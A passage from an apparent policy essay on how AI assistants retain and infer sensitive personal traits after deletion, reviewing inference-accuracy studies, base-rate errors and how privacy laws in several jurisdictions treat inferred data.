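Jarin and colleagues attribute the gap to an internal memory that users cannot see, but it may have other causes. They measured it after deleting the chats, and OpenAI says that deleted chats can take up to 30 days to leave its systems. ChatGPT might have drawn some answers from chats that the company had not yet erased. A few other answers may have been lucky guesses, since a user's gender or language is easy to guess even when the rest of the profile is unusual. Testing an account that had never received the facts would have shown how often an assistant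 guessed correctly, but the paper describes no such control.

### Removing one fact from ChatGPT

Suppose Dana wants ChatGPT to forget her brother's drinking. OpenAI's help page describes several controls with different effects. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up the subject less often but doesn't delete the source. Deleting the conversation may leave a saved memory that ChatGPT created from it, and deleting the saved memory leaves the conversation in her history.

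To remove the fact fully, she has to delete the saved memory and the chat in which she first mentioned it, then check for it in the memory summary, other chats, archived chats, files and connected apps. Turning memory off doesn't delete her past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns memory back on. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

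She could have avoided this by asking about her brother in a temporary chat, which does not create memories unless she later saves it, but she would have had to think of that before she started typing.

The other companies' controls also varied. In the tests, ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot let users delete their stored memories, and Replika had a memory page. The researchers could not find the delete-all option that Google's instructions described for Gemini. They also criticised several companies, including Anthropic and the maker of Replika, for not making clear how long they keep memories.

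### After the user deletes everything

Jarin and colleagues then used every deletion control they could find, waited 48 hours and asked about each fact again. The table gives the share of answers that revealed the right fact. For the first column, they had deleted the chats but not the saved memories. These rates are lower than the shares of facts in the earlier table because they asked each question several times. The first figure for Replika is again calculated from the paper's averages.

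| Assistant | Chats deleted, memories kept | Everything deleted | Everything deleted, after pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35% | 27% | 28% |
| Copilot | 25% | 24% | 2% |
| Replika | 26% | 13% | 18% |
| Gemini | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| Claude | 10% | 1% | 5% |

Every assistant still disclosed personal details after deletion in at least one of the two versions of the test. ChatGPT mentioned a user's bowel disease, visa approval and account of coming out, which are too specific to be guesses. Replika gave details of mental illness and self-harm. According to the paper, deletion substantially reduces such disclosures, and this was true for Claude and Gemini. But deleting ChatGPT's saved memories lowered the rate by less than a quarter, and deletion made almost no difference for Copilot in the ordinary test.

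A delay could explain much of this. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, and 48 hours is a small part of the 30 days it allows itself to erase chats. The researchers describe deleting ChatGPT's chats and saved memories but don't mention switching off the setting that lets it refer to chat history. OpenAI says turning off this setting schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Some of the accounts may also have changed systems during the test, because free accounts were due to move to dreaming in the weeks after its release in June.

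The delete-all option was missing from Gemini, so the researchers relied on the steps they had already used to delete its chats. The rate still fell from 10 per cent to zero without any additional deletion step. The researchers mention the 48-hour wait only for the later test, so the wait may explain the drop.

A fixed delay does not explain Copilot's results, however. After the same wait, Copilot revealed 24 per cent in the ordinary test and 2 per cent after pasted text. Either its deletions take effect at irregular speeds or something else differed between the two runs. Two invented users are too few to tell which.

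The study shows that facts can resurface two days after a user deletes them, but not that OpenAI keeps them permanently. Researchers could settle whether it does by asking again after 31 days and putting the same questions to a control account. If the two accounts then gave matching answers, the deletion was only slow. If ChatGPT still mentioned the bowel disease, the problem would be much more serious, because OpenAI would have kept using the information after its own deadline.

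A two-day delay in deletion can do harm. If Dana shares her account with her brother and deletes the conversation about him on Friday, he could still come across it on Sunday. The GDPR requires companies to erase data "without undue delay" when a person has a right to erasure, but Dana can't tell from the memory page when the data has been erased.

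## How accurately traits can be inferred

Deleting an entry gives Dana little protection if the assistant can infer the same trait again from the messages that remain. The dispute over Article 9 partly depends on how accurately it can do this. Solove thinks lists of sensitive data achieve little because software can derive sensitive facts from ordinary ones. That argument is strong if the software is usually right, but if it is mostly guessing, ordinary data reveal less than he fears and more people are falsely labelled. Published accuracy scores range from near-perfect to slightly better than chance, depending on the trait and on how the researchers checked the answers.

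### From Facebook likes to clues in text

The older method is statistical. A program learns which details go with which trait from data on many people whose traits are known, then applies those patterns to strangers. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used this method on the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers, who also supplied personal details and took psychological tests. They compressed a table of about 55,000 likes into 100 summary numbers per person and predicted traits from those.

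Their program's area under the curve (AUC) was 82 per cent for distinguishing Christians from Muslims, 88 per cent for gay men from straight men, and 67 per cent for single people from those in a relationship. The AUC is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the trait than to a randomly chosen person without it, so 50 per cent is no better than a coin toss. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a later article, reports that the study could predict sexuality and ethnicity "in more than 80% of the cases". A reader could easily take that to mean that 80 per cent of the labels were right, which an AUC does not show.

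A language model can infer people's traits from general knowledge, without a training set of people whose traits are known. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a writer who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

Researchers tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. The models guessed eight traits, including age, income and relationship status, but not religion or health. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time overall and 91.5 per cent of the time for relationship status. They estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers.

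Those percentages are weak evidence about people who give few clues. The researchers labelled the Reddit users' traits by reading their comments, without asking the users themselves, and recorded a trait only when they could infer it with reasonable confidence. This produced 1,066 labels out of a possible 4,160. The percentages therefore measure how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers on the quarter of cases where the text contained enough clues. Nobody knows how it would have done on the rest, or how often the human readers were wrong.

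*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt for listing everything a model can infer about a user from a conversation, with a confidence score for each item. Explicit statements score at least 0.9, and "very speculative but plausible" guesses score 0.1 to 0.29. The model assigns these scores itself, so only checking many guesses against the truth can show whether those scored 0.6 are right 60 per cent of the time.

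### Why a good detector can usually be wrong

The chance that a detector's label is correct depends on how common the trait is, as well as on how accurate the detector is. Suppose that 2 per cent of an assistant's users have a certain trait, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 180 of the 200 who have the trait and 490 of the 9,800 who do not. Only 180 of the 670 flagged users, or about 27 per cent, would have the trait.

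The share of people with the trait whom a detector catches is its recall, here 90 per cent. The share of its flags that are right is its precision. If p is the share of users with the trait, r the recall and f the share of other users wrongly flagged, then:

precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

The same detector does much better on common traits:

| Share of users with the trait | Share of flags that are right |
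|---|---|
| 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 50% | 95% |

The problem is easy to miss with other measures. The detector in the 2 per cent example is right for 94.9 per cent of all users, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right for 98 per cent. The detector's AUC is 92.5 per cent, higher than Kosinski and colleagues achieved for religion.

A flag that is usually wrong can still be valuable, because the trait is 13 times as common among flagged users as among all users. An advertiser would pay for a list of the flagged users. Someone looking for people to harass might too, and may not care about the 490 people flagged by mistake.

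### Religion in donated chats

The best tests use real conversations from people who have stated their own traits. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. These appear to be the same donors whose health memories Zaman and Hoque studied. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to guess traits from the rest.

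A model's guesses about users' country, gender and age group, based on their chats, were scored with weighted F1. This measure combines precision and recall for each group, then averages the results weighted by group size, with 1 as a perfect score. The model reached 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23, so the model had clearly learned something from the chats. For most users whose country or gender the model could identify reliably, the first tenth of their history was enough.

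The accuracy for religion is harder to judge. The researchers tested the model on 212 of the Indian donors, with Hindu, Muslim, Christian and other as the options. It scored 0.71 from their ChatGPT histories and 0.83 from their YouTube searches, where people had looked up particular prayers. But the study gives no baseline for religion and does not report how many donors belonged to each faith. A program that always guesses the largest faith scores 2m²/(1 + m), where m is that faith's share of the group. About 80 per cent of Indians are Hindu, so if the donors resembled the country, always guessing "Hindu" would also have scored 0.71.

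The chats may therefore have given the model no information about religion, or a good deal if the donors were more religiously mixed than India as a whole. The score is even less informative about small minorities such as Sabbath-observant Jews, for whom the base-rate problem is worst. The YouTube result is more persuasive, since always guessing Hindu would score 0.83 only if about 88 per cent of the group were Hindu.

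### Depression, mood and personality

In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. Each person also answered the PHQ-8, eight questions about depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks. As a baseline, 195 of the 766 scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms but is not a diagnosis.

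As a group, these 195 people discussed mental health in 5.7 per cent of their ChatGPT conversations, compared with 3.1 per cent for the others. They also had 14.2 per cent of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7 per cent. Yet the best of the researchers' programs for identifying individuals had an AUC of only 59 per cent. It flagged 49 per cent of the people with symptoms, but only 34 per cent of those it flagged had symptoms, not much more than the roughly 25 per cent of the whole group who did. By these figures, the program flagged roughly 280 people, about 185 of whom were below the threshold.

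A message Dana sends late at night is therefore very weak evidence of depression. The assistant could combine it with what she wrote, but Sehgal and colleagues had whole histories and still concluded that the signal was too weak for screening.

The study's programs relied on simple features, such as how often a person used certain types of word. A current language model that read the conversations might do much better, especially for users who mention a diagnosis. The histories covered a median of 13 active months, while the questionnaire covered two weeks. The result is good evidence that counting words is a poor way to detect depression, but it doesn't show how well a company with a stronger model could do.

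*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher scores, but from simulated conversations. One model played each of 240 people profiled in a US health survey, chatting about a difficult period, and another played the chatbot. GPT-5.4 then read each conversation and tried to recover 21 facts from the person's profile. It made a guess about mental health conditions in 234 of the 240 conversations, and its first guess was right 94.9 per cent of the time.

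These conversations were all about emotional difficulties, whereas most of the real histories were about other things. The invented users also revealed more about their mental health than real people do. Wang and colleagues compared their chats with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both revealed about nine of the 21 facts on average, but evidence about mental health conditions appeared in 97.5 per cent of the invented chats and 57.5 per cent of the real sessions. The real sessions more often revealed facts such as age and sex. The study shows that a model can accurately interpret a frank conversation about mental health, but not that it can detect an illness from requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas.

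None of these studies measured mood at a particular moment, which would require comparing a model's guesses with people's own reports of how they felt as they typed. Research on personality comes closest. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained models on 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people to sort each person into one of three levels per trait. The models beat chance in several cases but not all. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the best accuracy was 61 per cent, and that the models did relatively well on emotional stability and poorly on conscientiousness. Chance would be 33 per cent if the three levels were equally common. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, compared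 three language models' guesses with personality tests taken by 555 interviewees and urged caution about using such guesses in psychology or medicine.

### Relationships and disability

Models seem to infer relationship status well when the text contains clues. GPT-4 agreed with human readers on 91.5 per cent of the labelled Reddit profiles. GPT-5.4 was right in 93.5 per cent of the 107 invented conversations, involving fictional people, in which it made a guess.

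The quality of a relationship is harder to infer than its existence. In the invented conversations, GPT-5.4's first guess about how often a person got emotional support was right only 39.6 per cent of the time. Dana mentions in passing that she has a brother, but even her friends might misjudge whether she can rely on him. None of these studies tested guesses about third parties, such as the guess that a brother who drinks is an alcoholic.

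The evidence on disability is the thinnest. Wang and colleagues included physical health conditions among their 21 facts, but GPT-5.4 guessed at them in only one of the 240 conversations. None of the other studies tested whether a model could tell that a user was blind, deaf or in chronic pain. Some disabilities are probably easy to infer, since a request that mentions a screen reader strongly suggests a visual impairment. Others may leave few traces in text.

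| Trait | Best available measurement | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 212 Indian ChatGPT users | Weighted F1 of 0.71 | No baseline |
| Depressive symptoms | 766 ChatGPT users who took a questionnaire | AUC of 59%; 34% of flags right | Simple word-based programs |
| Mental health conditions | 240 invented conversations | First guess right 94.9% of the time | Invented users reveal too much about their mental health |
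| Mood at the time of writing | None | None | Nobody recorded mood as people typed |
| Relationship status | Reddit profiles | First guess right 91.5% of the time | Human readers supplied the answers |
| Emotional support | 164 invented conversations | First guess right 39.6% of the time | Invented users |
| Disability | None | None | Physical health guessed only once |

Models infer traits well when people discuss the subject or leave specific clues, as many users of assistants do. Real-world scores are much lower when people say little about the subject, so these results do not support the claim that an assistant can infer any sensitive trait from any ordinary data. The scores may soon be out of date, because better models will detect clues that Llama 3.3 missed, although no model can recover a trait that left no trace in the text.

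### What a wrong label does to a person

Errors are more common for some groups than others. Zaman and Garimella found that Llama 3.3 labelled 165 of 360 women as men but only 56 of 697 men as women. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group, and it got the country right for only 53 per cent of Pakistani users. When it named a country outside the four in the study, that country was the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases.

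The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found that it associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with the West, fluent English with Americans and modern interests with the young. Such explanations do not always reflect what produced an answer, but the model's errors fit these associations. It could get every line of the profile wrong for a 50-year-old Pakistani woman who writes software in good English, while it would identify a young male programmer correctly. Zaman and Garimella consider both people harmed, the woman by misrepresentation and the man by exposure.

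A label can do damage even if the guess behind it was reasonable. When a system saves "has the trait" and discards the 27 per cent, later software cannot tell the guess from a fact. If that software relies on the label, it will make further wrong guesses with too much confidence. Other people, such as a hostile landlord, may also act on a false label. The EU court treats a label that names a sensitive trait as special category data even when the label is wrong.

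Commercial profiling already produces labels without good grounds. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Privacy*, set up new accounts with Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri, asked questions that fitted invented personalities, and then requested the companies' data about each account. Over 20 months and 24,530 questions, they found no labels from Siri. Google Assistant sometimes labelled accounts that nobody had used, and gave different labels when asked the same questions at different times. Labels could take days to appear, so a user who checked her profile soon after a conversation might miss a mistake.

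### What the accuracy principle demands

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account why it uses the data. The controller must also be able to show that it complies.

It isn't obvious how the requirement that personal data be accurate applies to a guess. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant asked for his marked exam script. The CJEU held that his answers were personal data, and that their accuracy depended on the purpose for which they were collected. Wrong exam answers are not inaccurate data, because they correctly record what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, "software estimated a 27 per cent chance of depression in March" could be an accurate record of a calculation, but "Dana is depressed" is inaccurate if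 she is not.

Labelling every entry an estimate would not be enough to satisfy the rule, because accuracy also depends on how the entry is used. If the assistant treats a 27 per cent estimate as a fact when it answers the user, the entry is not accurate enough for that use. A careful company would store each estimate with its date and the messages it was based on, and would let it expire. Expiry matters most for moods. The prompt in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* is meant to extract stable aspects of the user rather than one-time statements, and a model that applies it too broadly could record one bad evening as a lasting trait.

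Under Recital 71, which is not binding, companies should also use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures for profiling and minimise the risk of errors. A company can measure its error rate only by comparing its guesses with the truth, so it needs some users to state their religion or health. It could ask volunteers for explicit consent, as the researchers did. If it won't do that, it has little basis for claiming that its guesses are accurate.

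Dana can also contest an entry and, under Article 18 of the GDPR, require the company to restrict its use of the data while it checks whether they are correct. The company rarely has better evidence of a belief or mood than her own word, so in practice it should accept her correction.

### Removing clues and rewording messages

The simplest defence is to delete names, places and other identifying details. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that blanked out every place, person, date, age and organisation it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 per cent, which is still high given that the tool had removed places. The tool worked best on openly stated facts. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the traits human readers had found easiest to identify, but by only 8 on the hardest, because subtle clues such as "hook turn"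 stayed in the text.

Zaman and Garimella removed whole messages in which people described themselves and found that a model could still guess their country and gender. They didn't run the model on the full histories, so it is unclear how much the removal reduced its accuracy.

Rewording looks more promising. Dash and colleagues trained open models to warn users about what a query might reveal and to suggest a safer version. In their tests, more than 94 per cent of the reworded queries no longer let the system attribute the sensitive information to the user. They also checked that each new query stayed close in meaning to the original, which is a weaker test than checking that the user got an equally good answer. *Say Something Else* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which one model tries to infer personal facts from a passage and another judges whether the user achieved the goal of the conversation.

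A tool that rewords one query at a time may also miss clues that reveal a trait only in combination. Taken separately, Dana's mentions of her Friday evenings and her caterers would not need rewording. To catch the combination, the tool would have to keep a record of what she had already revealed, which would be another profile. The tool would protect her best if it ran on her own computer, since an online service would receive the original text.

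People could reword their messages, but they would have to recognise the clues, and few would guess that a complaint about traffic can reveal their city. The survey *Beyond PII* (2025) asked people to rate what a chatbot could work out from short texts, then to rewrite the texts to hide that information. Wang and colleagues, summarising research on such strategies, write that users may struggle to anticipate or prevent these inferences.

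Companies could also train models to refuse to profile people. When Staab and colleagues asked models to infer personal traits in 2023, Google's refused most often, declining 10.7 per cent of requests, and many of those refusals seemed to be reactions to upsetting subjects in the comments being analysed. Refusals might stop a stranger from profiling someone with a public chatbot, but they would not stop a company that profiles its own users or anyone who runs an open model.

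How well rewording works for Dana depends on what she needs. She can ask for image descriptions without mentioning her screen reader, and how to support "someone who drinks too much" without mentioning her brother, although advice about a brother might differ from advice about a colleague. For the party, she could ask for caterers who use no pork or shellfish and keep meat and milk apart, but any capable model would recognise these as kosher rules. To hide this, she would have to ask for a list of all the caterers in town and pick out the kosher ones herself.

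## Whether a workable legal rule can be written

Dana cannot disguise every clue in her messages, so her protection depends on what the company may do with the clues it receives. Those limits are uncertain in the EU because the CJEU has never said how strongly data must point to a trait before Article 9 applies. Elsewhere, some lawmakers and regulators have explicitly included inferences in their rules, while others have made the rules depend on the company's purpose, its need for the data, or the harm that misuse could cause.

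### Laws that name inferences

The Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) covers health data held by apps and websites, which mostly fall outside HIPAA, the federal law on medical records. It protects personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health status. This includes information that a company derives from non-health data to connect a person with a health condition, including "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data by any means". The Act also defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", so a company collects health data when its software concludes that a user is depressed, even if the user never mentioned their health.

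The company may do so only with her consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something she has requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. If she asks for deletion, the company must also delete her data from its archives and backups. The Act covers only health data, so it does not protect information about her religion.

Colorado has a longer list of traits. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* (2023) define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions a company draws from personal data that "are used to indicate" a person's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health condition, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. In one example, web browsing data may not be sensitive in general but become so when a company infers a sexual orientation from them. Colorado thus settles a question the CJEU has left open,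 by treating weak clues as ordinary data until somebody draws the conclusion. The department's *Proposed Draft Amendments to the CPA Rules* (2025) kept inferences in the definition.

A company needs consent for sensitive inferences, but the Colorado Department of Law's *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data* makes an exception for short-lived ones about people over 13. The company must delete the inference within 24 hours or when processing is finished, whichever comes first. The purpose of the processing must be obvious to a reasonable consumer. The company must not use the inference for any undisclosed purpose or share it with anyone, including processors, the firms that handle data on its behalf.

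The exception suits a language model, which makes many passing guesses. If Dana asks for a present for her nephew and the model briefly assumes that the family is Jewish, the company might not need her consent, but it would need consent to save "observes the Sabbath". If the reply mentions the family's religion, however, the inference stays in her chat history. A small app that runs on another firm's model may also be sharing every inference with a processor, so the exception favours companies that run their own models.

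### Tests of purpose and certainty

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's list of special categories after Brexit, but its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reads the list more narrowly than the CJEU does. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Publishes New Guidance on Special Category Data*, the ICO used to ask whether a company could infer the trait with "a reasonable degree of certainty". An "educated guess" did not count unless the company had set out to make such inferences. Inside Privacy expected the test to be difficult to apply because it was hard to tell an educated guess from a reasonably certain inference. A company would have had to decide, for example, whether the earlier 75 per cent estimate for Dana's Sabbath observance was certain enough.

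The ICO dropped the certainty test in April 2024. Under its current guidance, *What is special category data?*, information that clearly reveals a trait, such as a statement that Mr X is married to Mr Y, is still special category data by itself. Other information is covered if the company intends to infer a listed trait or to "treat someone differently on the basis of inferred information" about one, however confident it is in the inference. In the ICO's example, a social media user's post that they are at a place of worship is unlikely to be special category data until the platform infers a religion from it or uses it to target advertising.

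The CJEU held that a company's purpose makes no difference, so the same post might receive more protection in Dublin than in Belfast. The ICO kept its approach in *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decisions that it updated in March 2026 to reflect the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The draft restricts decisions with significant effects, such as refusing a loan, that a company makes using special category data, even inferred data, and without meaningful human involvement. The company needs either explicit consent or both a contractual or legal ground and a substantial public interest.

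California also relies on purpose, but gives consumers a right to object instead of requiring consent. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), in force since January, treat information as sensitive if it reveals religious beliefs or is "collected and analyzed" concerning a consumer's health. Consumers can tell a business to limit its use of such information to what an average customer would reasonably expect. This right does not apply to information that a business handles "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer".

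Two of the agency's examples resemble what an assistant does. A website may use what people type into a search box about their illnesses to find articles, as long as it infers nothing about them. A religious bookshop may advertise other religious goods to its customers during a visit, but not use sensitive information to profile them. By analogy, an assistant could answer Dana's question about antidepressants without offering her the right to limit. If it then used the question to describe her health in her profile, it would have to offer her that right, unless an average user would expect that.

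That last condition weakens the rule for memory features. The agency judges customers' expectations partly by how clearly a company describes its purposes, including in its marketing, so a company that advertises an assistant that remembers everything can argue that its customers expect it to.

California gives people a firmer right to see inferences. The California Attorney General (2022) concluded that consumers may ask a business for the inferences it has made about them, unless a legal exception applies. *California AG Interprets Inferences Under CCPA*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the examples "married" and "likely voter", neither of which is on the state's list of sensitive information.

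### Maryland's rule of strict necessity

The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024) lets a company collect or use sensitive data only if this is "strictly necessary to provide or maintain a specific product or service" that the person has requested. The company may never sell the data. A person's consent does not make an unnecessary use legal. Byte Back's *Maryland Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (2024) attributes the rule to the argument that limits on companies protect people better than consent forms do. It also says that the legislators added the rule to a law whose structure still assumes consent.

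Maryland's privacy act did not originally mention inferred traits in its definition of sensitive data. The Maryland General Assembly's *Data Privacy Act*, an amendment that became law on 31 May 2026, added them. The new wording, quoted in Sourcepoint's *Maryland Becomes First State to Ban Targeted Food Pricing*, covers data inferred by a company that "alone or in combination with other data, is used to indicate" any category of sensitive data. These categories include a person's precise location and whether the user is a child. Sourcepoint considers the wording broader than the equivalent rules in other states.

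It is hard to decide what service Dana has requested. If it is "an assistant that remembers me", almost any entry is necessary, and the rule restricts very little. If it is an answer to today's question, hardly any saved entry is necessary, and the rule comes close to banning memory for health and religion. Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* (2025), an article by three outside lawyers, calls the standard undefined and ambiguous in practice. A lawyer for an advertising company, quoted in AdExchanger's *Don't Sleep On Maryland's Strict New Data Privacy Law*, found it "very limiting if you take it at its word".

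A middle reading would work in the case of Dana's screen reader. If she tells the assistant to describe images in every chat, she has requested a specific service, and the company has to save that instruction to provide it, but does not have to save "is blind or has low vision". Read this way, the rule would require companies to store the instruction without the reason, a practice that consent rules only encourage.

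### Harm in Brazil and China, and no list in India

Article 11 of Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, extends the rules on sensitive data to any processing that reveals a sensitive trait and may harm the person. A caterer that records kosher orders so that it can deliver them could argue that the processing is harmless, but a broker that sells a list of the same customers could not.

Under Article 28 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, personal information is sensitive if its leak or misuse could easily damage a person's dignity or endanger their safety or property. The article lists religious belief, health, financial accounts and movements as examples, so other information can qualify. To process sensitive information, a company must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need, and it generally has to obtain separate consent.

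India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 has no separate category for sensitive data. Companies need consent, or one of a limited set of permitted uses, to process data about a user, whether the data record her taste in music or her depression. This avoids the question of whether a mention of kosher caterers reveals a user's religion, but it also gives the record of depression no extra protection. The government can impose further duties on particular companies, based partly on how sensitive their data are.

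### Dana's profile under eight laws

The table applies these laws to the ten lines of Dana's profile. It assumes that someone could identify her brother and that each law protects him too. No court has applied any of these rules to an assistant's memory, so the answers are only the most likely readings.

| Law | Lines protected | Lines that depend on use or interpretation | What the company must do |
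|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Blindness, depression, brother's alcoholism | Screen reader, seeing no point in work, family strain, brother's drinking | Obtain consent, or need the data for a service that the person described has requested |
| Colorado | Blindness, Sabbath observance, depression, brother's alcoholism | Screen reader, Fridays, caterers, brother's drinking | Obtain consent before saving an inference |
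| California | Blindness, Sabbath observance, depression, brother's alcoholism | Screen reader, caterers, brother's drinking | Assess the risks, disclose inferences on request, and let people limit unexpected uses |
| United Kingdom | Blindness, Sabbath observance, depression, brother's alcoholism, probably the screen reader | Fridays, caterers, brother's drinking | Obtain explicit consent |
| Maryland | Blindness, Sabbath observance, depression, brother's alcoholism | Screen reader, Fridays, caterers, brother's drinking | Show strict necessity and never sell the data |
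| Brazil | Blindness, Sabbath observance, depression, brother's alcoholism | Any line that reveals a listed trait and may cause harm | Obtain specific consent or use another listed ground |
| China | Blindness, Sabbath observance, depression, brother's alcoholism | Any line whose leak could easily cause harm | Show a specific purpose and sufficient need, and generally obtain separate consent |
| India | None as sensitive data | None | Obtain consent or rely on a permitted use for all ten lines |

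Seven of the eight laws give extra protection to the saved label "is depressed", and six give it to "observes the Sabbath". Legislators therefore largely agree on how to treat saved labels, whether they approached the problem through inference, purpose, necessity or harm. They disagree about the ordinary remarks from which a system derives those labels.

### Whether a company can know in advance

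A company can search its user profiles for entries that name a religion or an illness, so a rule about saved labels is fairly easy to follow. Colorado's definition comes close to being such a rule. Companies will still make mistakes, because they need software to recognise the labels, but they know what to look for.

A company's purpose is harder to establish when a general model does the inferring. A retailer that compiles a list of Muslim customers has plainly decided to do so. An assistant's engineers may only have instructed a background process to note whatever would help in later chats. If the process then records that Dana is depressed, the company could say it never intended to infer anything about her health. The second part of the ICO's test weakens this excuse, because the company saves entries so that the assistant will treat users differently. A regulator could also check the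 instructions for intent, since telling a process to record a user's character and circumstances shows an intention that telling it to record preferred file formats does not.

Washington's definition is broad but leaves important terms undefined. Quarles' *Diving into the Washington My Health My Data Act*, a law firm's guide, notes that health status includes "social interventions", which the Act never defines. A company could reasonably be unsure whether a note that Dana attends a support group for relatives of drinkers describes one. A harm test would also leave the company unsure, because it would have to predict what a thief, an employer or a future owner would do with each entry.

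All these rules work less well on a profile made up of compressed numbers, because a search for labels would find nothing. Colorado's access rules help a little. When people ask for their data, a company must include its inferences and either avoid "incomprehensible internal codes" or explain them, though it cannot explain a pattern it doesn't understand.

A rule about results would cover such systems. The Maryland Act forbids companies from processing personal data in a way that unlawfully denies people equal enjoyment of goods or services because of traits such as religion or disability. Whatever form the profile takes, an authority could test for this with pairs of invented users who differ only in one of these traits. These tests could detect an assistant that hid job advertisements from disabled users, but not one that only held too much information about them.

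### Moods and relatives

None of the eight laws lists mood. Washington's comes nearest because its definition of health status includes symptoms and "psychological" and "behavioral" interventions, so a run of despairing messages might qualify. China's definition could cover a record of Dana's low moods if a leak would humiliate her. California protects data from measurements of the nervous system, but not data inferred from other information. Her distress would therefore be sensitive data if a headband detected it from her brain activity, but not if an assistant detected it in her typing, unless the assistant's conclusion concerned her health. The EU's rules on emotion recognition also treat emotions inferred from the body differently from those inferred from words.

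Relationships are not on the lists either, although a fact about a relative's health can be. The necessity rules in Washington and Maryland both require that the person the data describe requested the service, and Dana's brother did not. If the entry about his drinking is health data about him, the company cannot save it at all under Maryland's rule, and in Washington it would need his consent, not Dana's.

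This protects Dana's brother better than any right to find and erase an entry he has never heard of. But Dana would have to explain the family situation again each time she asked for advice. The company could save a vaguer note, such as "is supporting a relative through a difficult time", which describes Dana and reveals much less about her brother.

### Enforcement so far

Authorities outside the EU have mostly applied these ideas to advertising and location data. In November 2024 South Korea's privacy regulator fined Meta about 21.6 billion won, partly because it had grouped Facebook users by sensitive subjects such as religion and homosexuality, based on the pages they liked and the ads they clicked. The US Federal Trade Commission's case against the data broker Kochava also involves sensitive inferences, according to a commentary on JD Supra. In July 2025 California's attorney general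 acted against the health information website Healthline. *Now in Effect*, a law firm's note on Mondaq, cites that case as a sign that the state wants companies to collect less health-related data.

Maryland's law is too new to judge because it has applied to companies' processing only since 1 April 2026. According to Usercentrics' *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act (MODPA)*, a vendor's overview, only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and $25,000 for repeated ones. Until April 2027, the attorney general may give a company 60 days to fix a violation. In Washington, users can sue over violations of the state's Act through its consumer protection law, so they would not have to wait for an official to act.

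California relies heavily on companies to police themselves, an outcome Ohm warned about. A business that processes sensitive information must write a risk assessment that weighs the benefits against harms such as stigma and emotional distress. It cannot describe its purpose as "to improve our services". If the processing began before the regulations took effect, the assessment is due by the end of 2027. An executive must then certify to the agency that the company completed its assessments, but the agency sees them only if it asks. An executive who certifies falsely could be charged with perjury.

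Colorado may soon have rules written for AI assistants. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 rulemaking document, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), covers chatbots under separate consumer protection powers.

### What each rule costs

California's approach interferes least with useful services, because a company may profile users until they object. It gives little protection to people who never find the setting, who are probably most users. India's uniform rule protects ordinary data well, but if every entry needs the same consent, users may click through a request about depression as quickly as one about music. Maryland's rule gives the strongest protection against a company that wants to collect everything. How much it restricts useful services depends on how the courts define a service, and disabled users have the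 most to lose from a narrow definition.

The UK's test doesn't apply to a caterer who saves an order to deliver it, but it also leaves a gap for data that nobody has analysed yet. If other people could obviously infer something sensitive from that data, the ICO tells companies to think about fairness, but the companies don't need explicit consent.

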